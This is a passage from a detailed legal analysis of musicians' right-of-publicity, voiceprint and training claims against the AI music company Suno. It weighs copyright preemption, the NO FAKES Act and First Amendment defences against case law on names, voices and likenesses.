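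The musicians can question whether Suno has fully described its data, as Universal and Sony already do by alleging that v6 learned indirectly from unlicensed music. This could conceivably have happened through preference data, because customers of the older models were choosing between songs those models had made. But their choices would mostly teach v6 what listeners enjoy, and it is hard to see how they could teach it one fiddler's tone. Training v6 on songs made by the older models would pass on a musician's sound far more effectively, and discovery could show whether Suno did that.

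### Three artists and one model

#### The label signed and the artist opted in

If a Warner singer agrees in writing that fans may make songs with her voice, she has little ground for complaint when they do. The musicians' class definition would also exclude her, but only within the scope and duration of her consent.

People could disagree about what a licence covers. Axios reports that singer-songwriter Ali Gatie is already trying out such a product, in which fans remix his songs on Suno by changing the lyrics and production style. Permission for those remixes would not naturally cover a user who types "Ali Gatie" into the ordinary text box and asks for something new. It also would not excuse anything Suno did with earlier models, unless he had agreed to release past claims.

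#### The label signed and the artist did not

Sam Moore probably belongs here, if Warner's licence includes Atlantic's older records. He died ten months before Warner made its deal, so he could not have opted in. Laurel Massé, who sang on The Manhattan Transfer's early albums for Atlantic, may be in the same position.

Suno's best argument is that permission to train on a recording would be useless if the model could not learn from the singing on it. That argument seems right, though limited. A model can hardly learn soul music from "Soul Man" without using the vocals, and Moore's widow would struggle to object to his small contribution to v6's general singing ability.

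But v6 can learn to sing soul without learning to produce Moore's voice when somebody types his name. If it does produce his voice, Suno is using something that Atlantic probably had no right to license and that Suno promised to leave to Warner's artists. The amended complaint's argument is strongest for this group. Even so, his widow would have to show that the voice is recognisably his, and Suno could demand to see his contracts.

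#### No licence at all

If Suno's account is accurate, it did not train v6 on the Chicks' Sony recordings, so the training accusation fails for those recordings, as does any claim that v6 contains voiceprints made from them. The Chicks could still object when Suno accepts their names and puts one in a title or lyric, but any resemblance v6 derived from text is likely to be only one of genre. If Suno's account is wrong, they have a better case than Moore's widow, because nobody gave Suno any permission.

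It is not always clear which group a musician belongs to. Ed Calle very probably played on some Warner albums as a session musician, so Suno may have trained v6 on his saxophone playing without anyone asking him. Catalogues can also change owners. Colón made his best-known records for Fania, whose catalogue belongs to Concord, and Concord is due to merge with BMG, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. Suno could eventually get a licence to those records, though BMG's policy of voluntary participation should give his heirs a say.

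### Claims about v6 and the models it replaced

The licences give Suno a real defence against future accusations about training, at least for recordings that its partners had the right to license, but they help much less against the accusation about name prompts. They also make a class harder to manage. Suno asked almost nobody for permission to train its older models, but for v6 a court might have to find out who owned each musician's recordings, whether the owner had licensed them and what the musician's contract allowed. This gives Judge Kelley another reason to treat v6 separately if she certifies a class.

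The licences don't apply retroactively to v4.5, v5 and v5.5. BMG settled with Suno over its past use of BMG's recordings and compositions, and Warner settled a copyright suit, but neither announcement releases a performer's own claim. The musicians can therefore still seek damages for May 2025 to September 2026, when the three models they tested were on sale.

An injunction against Suno's old models is now less urgent. Courts don't usually let a defendant escape an order simply by stopping, since it could start again, but Suno would have trouble bringing the old models back. Its settlement with Warner required it to shut down its original model and build a new one on licensed material, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). Suno has announced only that it would "retire" the old models, not that it would delete them.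 If the musicians persuaded a court that the old weights contain voiceprints, BIPA's duty to destroy biometric data could apply to copies Suno keeps in storage, even if no customer uses them again.

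## Whether federal copyright law blocks the claims

Suno would not need the performers' permission if federal copyright law preempted, or displaced, their claims. Suno warned of "a shadow state law IP regime," arguing that Congress chose not to protect artistic style, Klein reported.

The musicians accept that copyright protects particular songs and recordings, and that anyone may write and sing in the manner of Jason Isbell. The argument for preemption is that Congress left people this freedom, and it would mean little if fourteen states and Puerto Rico could forbid the same imitation as a misuse of identity.

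### The two-part test in section 301

Most preemption disputes turn on section 301 of the Copyright Act, in force since 1978. In the official text on GovInfo, it covers state-law rights "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights within the general scope of" copyright. Courts divide the test into two parts:

1. **Subject matter.** The claim concerns a work of authorship in fixed form, such as a written song or a recording.
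2. **Equivalence.** The state-law right amounts to one of the copyright owner's own rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work.

Section 301 blocks a claim only if it meets both conditions.

The first condition can be met even by material that copyright doesn't protect. According to a congressional report quoted in the Department of Justice's *1844. Copyright Law*, states can't protect a work that is too unoriginal for copyright or has "fallen into the public domain". The Fifth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Ultraflo v. Pelican* (2017), where a manufacturer accused a competitor of taking its valve design. Copyright doesn't protect the design of a working valve, and the court held that Texas law couldn't protect it either. Suno can argue that states can't protect Isbell's style for the same reason, since the style is fixed in his records even though copyright doesn't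 protect it.

For the second condition, courts usually look for an "extra element", something the plaintiff must prove that is not part of copyright infringement. *How NY Courts Find Copyright Preemption of State Law Claims* (Soocher, 2021) reports that breach of contract typically has one, because the plaintiff must prove a promise, but that courts disagree about conversion, the wrongful taking of property. In the congressional report, publicity rights were expected to survive as long as they involved something different in kind from infringement, such as an invasion of personal rights.

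### Sound-alikes and conflict preemption

Section 114(b) of the act gives Suno another argument because it limits the copyright in a sound recording to the recorded sounds. A producer who licenses the song can hire a band to re-create a hit record, down to the singer's delivery, without infringing the original recording. Suno (2025) relied on this rule in *Justice*, arguing that even a "soundalike" of a plaintiff's recording would not infringe it.

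The section limits copyright and does not mention state law. But under conflict preemption, federal law can displace a state law that obstructs its purposes, even if the state claim survives the two-part test. Suno would argue that Congress deliberately left people free to imitate recordings, and that a state undermines that decision by making them pay for doing so.

When Congress has left something unprotected, the Supreme Court has sometimes let states protect it and sometimes not. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), it let California punish the piracy of recordings that federal copyright did not then cover, because Congress had left the matter to the states. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), it struck down a Florida law against using moulds to copy boat hulls, because it read federal patent law as leaving unpatented designs free for anyone to copy.

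*Goldstein* seems the better guide for claims over a recognisable voice. Section 114(b) limits what the owner of a recording can forbid, and that owner is often a label with no right to the singer's identity. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also rejected a section 114 defence in *Waits*. *Bonito Boats* is more persuasive for claims over a general style, because a state that let one person control the sound of Americana would be taking it away from every other musician.

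### Six rulings on names, pictures and voices

Federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on whether copyright law preempts publicity claims.

| Case | What the defendant did | Preempted? |
|---|---|---|
| *Brown v. Ames* (Fifth Circuit, 2000) | Sold blues musicians' recordings using their names and pictures without permission | No |
| *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (Ninth Circuit, 2001) | Put an old photograph of surfers in a clothing catalogue and sold shirts like theirs | No |
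| *Toney v. L'Oréal* (Seventh Circuit, 2005) | Kept a model's picture on hair-care packaging after her permission had expired | No |
| *Laws v. Sony Music* (Ninth Circuit, 2006) | Used a licensed sample of Debra Laws's "Very Special" in a Jennifer Lopez single | Yes |
| *Maloney v. T3Media* (Ninth Circuit, 2017) | Sold downloads of photographs of college basketball players | Yes |
| *In re Jackson* (Second Circuit, 2020) | Used a sample of 50 Cent's "In Da Club" on a mixtape, with his name in the track title | Yes |

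In the first three cases, the courts separated the person from the work. The *Toney* court reasoned that the identity of the woman in a photograph, unlike the photograph itself, has no author or fixed form. The surfers in *Downing* likewise objected to Abercrombie using their names and likenesses to sell clothes, not to the photograph itself. *Brown* is particularly useful to Isbell's side because the plaintiffs were musicians whose names appeared on recordings of their own performances, and the court still held that a name is not a work of authorship.

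*Toney* also concerned the Illinois publicity statute, on which the musicians base their first count. But the question was close. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, first ruled against the model in 2004, then reversed itself after rehearing the case.

The courts in the other three cases viewed the plaintiffs' claims as objections to the use of a copyrighted work. The Lopez single used Debra Laws's voice only as part of a recording that her label controlled and had licensed to Sony. The court distinguished *Midler*, where the agency had used an imitator rather than a recording of Midler. In *Maloney*, customers bought photographs for personal use, so the players were in effect trying to stop the distribution of the pictures. The court said that using the players' likenesses on merchandise or in advertising would be different.

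The rapper 50 Cent (Curtis Jackson) sued his rival Rick Ross over a free mixtape that sampled a recording of Jackson's voice. The Second Circuit, which covers New York and Connecticut, held that section 301 barred the claim about his voice because the voice came from the recording. It also found conflict preemption, mainly because Ross had not falsely implied that Jackson endorsed him and Jackson's claim served no substantial state interest distinct from copyright. The claim failed even though Ross had no licence for the sample. Jackson's former label held the right to sue over the recording.

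In these cases, publicity claims tend to survive when a company uses someone's identity to sell another product, and to fail when the plaintiff objects to the use of a recording or photograph as a work in itself. Courts don't apply this rough rule consistently, though. In August 2026 a court found preemption in a suit by a model named Delacruz, who said she had agreed to appear in a swimwear campaign only on social media but then appeared on billboards. The facts resemble those of *Toney*, but the result was the opposite. In *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) would probably have decided against conflict preemption.

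Suno's description of its technology makes *Laws* and *Jackson* less useful to the company. In *Justice*, Suno (2025) told the court that its tool "exclusively generates new sounds, rather than stitching together samples". If no Suno song contains any part of an Isbell record, his complaint about "Paper Bell" can't be about sampling. But the same fact brings Suno within the policy of section 114(b), so the company has good reason to rely more on conflict preemption.

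There is little law on whether copyright preempts publicity claims over AI products. In *Young v. NeoCortext*, a reality-television contestant sued the maker of a face-swapping app, which argued that copyright law preempted his publicity claim. The judge rejected that defence in 2023, but the app used existing pictures of named people, so the ruling doesn't settle whether copyright law preempts a claim over a new voice generated by a model. The law firm Perkins Coie expected the same defence in other suits over generative AI. The website DeviantArt also argued preemption in *Andersen*, the visual artists' case, and the judge put off deciding its motion.

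### What a Massachusetts court has to follow

None of the six rulings binds Kelley. She has to follow the Supreme Court and the First Circuit, which does not appear to have decided whether copyright law preempts a right-of-publicity claim.

The First Circuit's main precedent on the extra element is *Data General v. Grumman* (1994). A computer manufacturer sued a repair company for copying its diagnostic software, under both copyright law and Massachusetts trade-secret law. The trade-secret claim survived because it required a breach of confidence or similar wrongdoing, which copyright infringement does not. But the court warned that not every extra element is enough. A plaintiff can't avoid preemption merely by showing that unauthorised copying was also "commercially immoral".

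On that standard, the musicians probably can't rely on the fact that Suno makes money, or on the absence of consent, since infringement is also unauthorised. Their best extra element is recognition, because an identity claim requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant's material identifies a particular person, whereas a copyright owner need only show that someone copied protected material, whoever performed it.

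In *Justice*, the plaintiffs accused Suno of ingesting their names and "producer tags", the short audio signatures that producers put on their tracks. Suno (2025) argued in its reply brief that this claim failed the extra-element test because it was a copying claim in another form, but Saylor did not rule on the point.

### The musicians' three grounds

Isbell and colleagues give three reasons why their claims survive, and say that any one would be enough.

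The musicians' best argument is that each claim concerns a person's identity, which is not a work of authorship "however the identity was derived". *Toney*, *Downing* and *Brown* all support the main point, but the quoted phrase goes further than those cases. Nobody in them claimed that the defendant had extracted an identity by analysing copyrighted works, and Suno will argue that deriving an identity this way makes the case a copyright dispute.

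They also argue that the identity right and the recording copyright appear in different licences or belong to different people, so the two can't be equivalent. This argument is much weaker, because equivalence depends on what a right forbids, not on who owns it, and two people could own rights that forbid the same act. Laws and Jackson also sued over interests that they said were separate from the label's copyright, and both lost.

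The plaintiffs' remaining ground is that states have a substantial interest in protecting people rather than works. This argument fits the conflict preemption test in *Jackson* well, and it is easy to believe when a company puts a singer's name on a song the singer never performed. The plaintiffs cite section 301(b)(1) for this protection, but that clause preserves state law on subject matter outside copyright, so the citation belongs with their first ground. Section 301(b)(3) preserves rights that are not equivalent to copyright.

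### How each claim would fare

#### Name prompts

The claim about names should survive more easily than the one about sound. The name "Guy Forsyth" isn't a work of authorship, and Forsyth's objection to its use as the title of a Suno song doesn't depend on any recording. The main obstacle is *Jackson*, in which the Second Circuit let a rapper put 50 Cent's name in a track title. However, 50 Cent was on that track, whereas Forsyth isn't on the Suno song.

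Whether copyright law preempts the claims about sound could depend on the musician. *Waits* supports the claim if listeners recognise Tom Waits in a new vocal, but if they hear only fingerpicked Americana, the musician is asking state law to protect a style. The musicians therefore need evidence that people recognise the individual, both to defeat preemption and to prove that Suno used their identities.

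Maria Schneider, whose name the plaintiffs tested, shows the difficulty for composers. She writes down her chord voicings and orchestration, which are ordinary material for a copyright claim. A state right to stop others from using them would look much like copyright without its limits. A claim over Ed Calle's saxophone tone falls somewhere between a claim over her harmonies and one over Waits's voice.

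#### Training

Federal copyright law is most likely to block the musicians' claim over training. To learn what Isbell sounds like, Suno had to copy recordings, and copying is the first of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Even if the model captured traits that no single recording contains, as the musicians argue, Suno still learned them by copying several recordings. And while the traits are only stored in the model's weights, nobody hears them or recognises Isbell, so the training claim lacks the element that best distinguishes a publicity claim from a copyright claim.

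The plaintiffs' point that their claims would apply equally to public-domain songs may help Suno. When a copyright expires, anyone may copy and adapt the work, and Congress did not want states to restore the lost protection. A state law against learning from a public-domain vocal might do that.

The plaintiffs cannot avoid preemption by relying on old recordings either. Only state law used to protect recordings made before 15 February 1972, such as Sam & Dave's "Soul Man", and section 301 did not preempt it. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 changed that for conduct after its enactment.

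The conflict with copyright is even stronger for v6. Warner has the exclusive right to copy the recordings it owns and has licensed Suno to do so. If state law let each singer on those recordings forbid training, the licence would be worth much less. In the complaint, the plaintiffs deny any attempt to "control, burden, or interfere with" a licensee's use of a work. But they also ask for an order against capturing and storing musicians' identifying attributes, and it is hard to see how Suno could train a model on a licensed vocal without doing that. A ruling that the older training was fair use would create a similar conflict, since state law would then forbid copying that federal law allows.

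A narrower training claim might survive. If the musicians showed that Suno had labelled recordings by performer so that customers could request a particular one, they could argue that training was preparation for using that performer's name and recognisable voice. That argument would depend on the name-prompt claim, so they could no longer say that training is unlawful regardless of what a customer later types.

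#### Voiceprints

The BIPA count is the least likely to be preempted, provided that Suno made voiceprints. Measurements of a singer's voice are facts about the singer's body, not a work of authorship. BIPA's rules on consent, retention and security also have no counterpart in copyright law. A company licensed to copy every recording in its collection could still violate the act by measuring the singers' voices without their consent.

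A broader definition of "voiceprint" increases the risk that copyright law blocks the musicians' BIPA claim. If the definition included the tokens of any neural codec, a record label might need a written release from an Illinois singer before using such a codec to compress recordings it already owned. Suno could then argue that BIPA interferes with the ordinary use of copyrighted works. Kelley could avoid this conflict by reading "voiceprint" more narrowly, but that reading might defeat the claim anyway.

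### The NO FAKES Act

Congress could create a federal right instead of leaving the matter to state law. The leading proposal is the NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2024 and again, in both houses, in April 2025. It does not appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The 2025 text would give everyone a right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The right could last up to 70 years after death if the heirs kept using it. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It would make it unlawful to publish an unauthorised replica, or to offer a product designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. It has exceptions for uses such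 as news, commentary and parody.

Little of the musicians' case fits that description. A close imitation of Waits might count as a replica, but a song that merely evokes Isbell or uses his name in its title would not. Calle's saxophone playing wouldn't count either, because it isn't a voice. Training alone doesn't produce a replica, since someone must first generate a song. Suno would also argue, as it can under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, that its product is primarily a tool for making original music. The bill also requires knowledge that the material is an unauthorised replica, and its liability provisions would apply only to conduct after enactment.

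The 2025 text would not eliminate the claims in Boston either. It would override some state laws on digital replicas in expressive works, but it would preserve causes of action that existed on 2 January 2025. BIPA and the publicity laws that the musicians invoke predate that. Suno would still need to persuade Kelley that the Copyright Act itself bars the claims.

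## Whether naming a musician in a prompt is protected speech

Suno also argues that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers using a musician's name to describe a sound. If Suno is right, Isbell could lose even if copyright law doesn't bar the musicians' claims and he proves every element of Tennessee's statute. The amendment restrains governments, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) the Supreme Court has treated an award of damages in a private lawsuit as government action too.

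### The producer in the studio

Klein reports that Suno's lawyers compare a user who names a musician in a prompt to a producer who wants "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Isbell couldn't sue the producer, or a critic who compared a new singer to him.

The comparison protects Suno only if a customer's prompt is speech, like the producer's request, and the resulting song is expression too. A judgment against Suno would also have to burden the prompt or the song, for instance by making the company refuse prompts or withdraw its models.

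A typed request for music is speech, and a song ordinarily is too. The Supreme Court gave video games full protection in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), although players partly determine what happens in them. Suno's charging for its songs makes no difference, since novelists and record companies sell speech too. Suno may be protected even if it isn't the speaker. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and Suno can argue that its software is likewise a tool for making speech.

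The burden is harder to show. If "Jason Isbell" is only shorthand for a genre, a customer who can't use the name can type "Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar" and get much the same song. Suno says its software already makes that kind of substitution. But if the name produces something the description can't, such as Isbell's voice, it is more than shorthand.

### A violation before anyone types

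Isbell and the other plaintiffs anticipated this defence in their first complaint. They say Suno doesn't use names "merely as an aid to artistic expression", because it had designed its product and was selling it before any customer typed a name.

This usefully separates Suno's conduct from its customers' speech. A guitar maker has to pay for its wood even though its customers are artists. But the musicians use songs as evidence, and the order they want would affect which songs people can make.

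The musicians' reply also makes their claim more vulnerable to copyright preemption. The earlier they place the violation, the less it involves anyone's speech, but the more it resembles the copying of recordings, which copyright law governs. Placing it at the moment when a listener recognises Isbell in a song would reduce that problem but make the First Amendment a bigger obstacle.

Neither Klein nor Houghton reports any defence in the motion beyond speech, preemption, standing and the style tags. Suno might struggle to rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. The company says its customers choose the names, but its software writes the songs, and section 230 has an exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and New Jersey, applied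 that exception to a publicity claim.

### Rulings on AI output and model design

Judges have only begun to decide whether the First Amendment covers what AI systems produce. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. She also let the mother sue over the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

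The company sought an immediate appeal. FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), arguing that civil liability could threaten First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

People who use AI to express their own message have a stronger claim to protection than someone who types only the name "jason isbell". In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a political point by publishing a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. So an imitation of a living person's voice can be protected speech even if a computer made it.

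Suno could instead claim that designing the model is its own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of algorithms that only respond to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that an AI system's choices would always reflect a human's expressive decision. Suno's employees make choices about musical quality and which names to block, but the link between the name "Ed Calle" and a saxophone is harder to see as a message from anyone at the company.

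The free speech defence is probably weakest against the BIPA count. In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), an Illinois trial judge accepted that taking faceprints from public photographs involved some protected activity. She still let the case proceed because BIPA regulates how companies obtain biometric data, whatever message they want to convey. The same reasoning would apply to Suno if Kelley found that it made voiceprints.

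No court has issued a comparable ruling on publicity claims against the developer of a music generator. In *Andersen*, DeviantArt argued in a motion that the visual artists' publicity claims conflicted with the First Amendment, but the judge put off deciding that motion.

### The human cannonball

The Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). In his act at an Ohio county fair, Hugo Zacchini was shot from a cannon into a net. A television reporter filmed the act after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed all of it, about 15 seconds, on the evening news. The Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not prevent Zacchini from claiming damages.

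The majority reasoned that people who could watch the entire act at home would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair. Like copyright, the right of publicity gave performers a reason to invest in their work. Zacchini also wanted payment, not a ban on the broadcast.

The musicians can use *Zacchini* to show that a free-speech defense doesn't automatically defeat a performer's economic claim. They also allege that Suno floods the market with substitutes. But the station in *Zacchini* broadcast his entire performance, while Suno's songs are performances that Isbell never gave. The Supreme Court said little about imitations, so lower courts have had to devise their own tests.

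### How courts weigh publicity against speech

#### Transformative use

The California Supreme Court created the most influential test in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold prints and T-shirts of the drawing. The court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. In a close case, a judge can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. Saderup lost because the court found that he had used his skill to make an accurate portrait and had added nothing significant of his own.

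Two federal appeals courts applied the test to Electronic Arts' college football games in 2013. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts*, the game included a Rutgers quarterback with Ryan Hart's jersey number, height and weight, but not his name. Users could change the figure's appearance, but the Third Circuit held that this did not make the game transformative, because otherwise a company could copy anyone's likeness and avoid liability by letting users edit it. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result for another quarterback, Sam Keller, because the game showed him playing college football, the activity that had made him known.

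The musicians can cite *Hart* when Suno argues that its customers direct the music. But the facts in *Hart* were almost the reverse, because Electronic Arts copied Hart's physical details and left out his name, while Suno accepts Isbell's name in prompts but may have copied nothing that identifies him.

#### Predominant purpose

Missouri's supreme court chose a test that favours celebrities in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). Tony Twist, an ice hockey player known for fighting, sued over a *Spawn* comics character, a Mafia boss named Antonio "Tony Twist" Twistelli. The character didn't look like him, but the comics' creator had acknowledged naming the character after him, and there was evidence of marketing to hockey fans. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect a product that predominantly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity, even if it also has expressive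 content. A jury later awarded Twist $15 million.

This test could produce opposite results depending on whether a court treats the product as Suno's whole service or as a single song. The service makes songs of every kind, and most of them may have nothing to do with a named musician. But when a customer gets a song by typing "buddy guy", Guy's identity may well be its main attraction.

#### Commercial advertising

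Advertisements get less protection than other speech, and misleading ones get none. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), a supermarket chain took a page in a special issue of *Sports Illustrated* to congratulate Michael Jordan on entering the basketball Hall of Fame. The page mentioned no groceries but featured the chain's logo and slogan. The Seventh Circuit held that the page was commercial speech and let Jordan's publicity claim under Illinois law continue.

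The rule applies to speech that promotes something, not to all speech that someone sells. A subscriber's payment doesn't make a Suno song an advertisement, but the rule still covers an advertisement for Suno that contains a song.

Suno might ask for a stricter standard than any of these. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), an army sergeant sued over the film *The Hurt Locker*, saying its hero was based on him. He lost because the Ninth Circuit treated his claim as a restriction on the content of speech, which a state can rarely justify. But the court distinguished him from people who had built up the economic value of a performance or persona, as Isbell has.

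### Which test Kelley would use

The First Circuit does not appear to have adopted any of these tests. Missouri's test would favor the musicians, but they are not suing under Missouri law. The states whose laws they invoke limit the right in different ways, some by statute and some through court decisions.

| State | Limit on the right of publicity | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transformative use | *Comedy III* |
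| New Jersey | Transformative use, according to the Third Circuit | *Hart* |
| Ohio | A balance of interests that includes transformative use | *ETW v. Jireh* (2003) |
| Michigan | A title may use a name that relates to the work | *Parks v. LaFace Records* (2003) |
| Illinois | Many expressive works are exempt, but advertisements are not | Statute and *Jordan* |
| Tennessee | Commentary, parody and some other uses are exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them | Statute |
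| Washington | Musical compositions are exempt unless they falsely claim an endorsement | Statute |
| New York | News and art are exempt | *Foster v. Svenson* (2015) |
| Massachusetts | Only advertising and trade count, not incidental uses | *Tropeano v. Atlantic Monthly* (1980) |
| Florida | Only direct promotion counts | *Tyne* |

A state court's reading of the First Amendment doesn't bind a federal judge, so Kelley could apply one test to every claim. That would make the defence easier to decide for a whole class. But *Comedy III* also helps define what California's right of publicity covers, and she would need a good reason to ignore it when applying California law.

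The judge might avoid the constitutional question for many songs. If nobody can recognise the musician in a song, the claim fails under state law, and judges prefer not to decide constitutional issues unnecessarily.

### The tests applied to four examples

#### A private request

Suppose a customer asks Suno for a song like one of Isbell's, plays it at home and never publishes it. The request is speech, and the customer has probably not broken any publicity law, since these laws generally require commercial use. Suno's free plan permits only personal, non-commercial use, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review.

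Suno can't rely entirely on the customer's privacy, however. People played the football games at home too, but the courts in *Hart* and *Keller* judged what Electronic Arts had sold them. The advertising rule wouldn't apply to Suno, and the result under the transformative test would depend on the song. Under Missouri's test, the musicians could argue that a customer who typed only a musician's name was paying mainly for the musician's identity.

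#### A song in the right genre

When the plaintiffs typed "Carly Simon" into v5, they got a song that Suno described as "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter". If a listener would notice only that style, Suno should win under the transformative test, because Simon contributed at most an idea of the genre. Suno would probably win under Missouri's test too, unless using her name is enough by itself to make it liable. A customer can get such a song without naming a musician. The Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review article reports that a prompt for lo-fi dancehall about heartbreak in a club produced, in one result, a man singing in Jamaican Patois.

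The analysis changes if Suno puts the musician's name in the title. In *Parks*, Rosa Parks sued over an OutKast song called "Rosa Parks", which told other musicians to "move to the back of the bus" but was not about her. The Sixth Circuit applied a rule that protects a name in a title unless it is wholly unrelated to the work or merely a disguised advertisement. The court found the connection between her name and the song doubtful enough to need a trial.

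Under that rule, Suno would struggle to explain why it called a blues song "Guy Forsyth" if the lyrics have nothing to do with him. It could say the title describes the style. The song it made from the rapper Common's legal name is easier to defend because its chorus, which includes the words "Three names, one man", is at least partly about the name.

#### A recognisable imitation of a living singer

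Suppose listeners agree that a Suno song sounds exactly like Tom Waits. Suno would call the song transformative because its melody and lyrics are new. A California appeals court rejected a similar argument in *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011). No Doubt had let Activision use its members' likenesses in a video game to perform three of the band's songs, but players could also make the digital band perform other people's songs. The court held that the figures were not transformative because they were exact copies of the musicians doing what they were famous for.

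A court could say the same of a synthetic Waits singing a song he never sang. Missouri's test would also favour him, especially if the customer had typed only his name. In *Midler*, the Ninth Circuit said the First Amendment protects using someone's identity for an informative or cultural purpose, but not a use that "merely exploits" the person. A parody of Waits would have such a purpose. Suno would have more trouble showing one for a song prompted only by his name, though it could argue that new music is always cultural.

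Judge Oetken's ruling in the voice actors' case against Lovo supports the singer on New York state law. But Lovo sold narration, so the ruling is less helpful in deciding how much protection a song deserves.

#### A tutorial that names an artist

A tutorial is ordinarily protected speech, even if it teaches people to imitate somebody. Isbell and the other plaintiffs cite a September 2025 video in which Travis Nicholson explains how to make Suno's software sound like any artist. He suggests replacing the artist's name with descriptions of the overall tone. Nicholson has no disclosed financial relationship with Suno, and a musician would have little chance of winning damages for his advice.

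If a company pays for a tutorial that uses an artist's name to sell subscriptions, the advertising rule is likely to apply. The closest precedent is the Third Circuit's decision in *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films* (2008). N.F.L. Films had made a 22-minute television programme about a new football video game, using 13 seconds of old recordings of the late broadcaster John Facenda. N.F.L. Films called the programme a documentary, but the court compared it to an infomercial and ruled for Facenda's estate under Pennsylvania's publicity statute.

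Suno's affiliates earn commissions, so their videos look more like advertising than Nicholson's does. But their videos also teach, and a court would have to decide whether the sales pitch can be separated from the lesson. Suno could also argue that "this sounds like Justin Bieber" truthfully describes a product. In *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), the Ninth Circuit let a perfume seller advertise its product as a copy of Chanel No. 5, but that was a trademark case and did not involve anyone's right of publicity.
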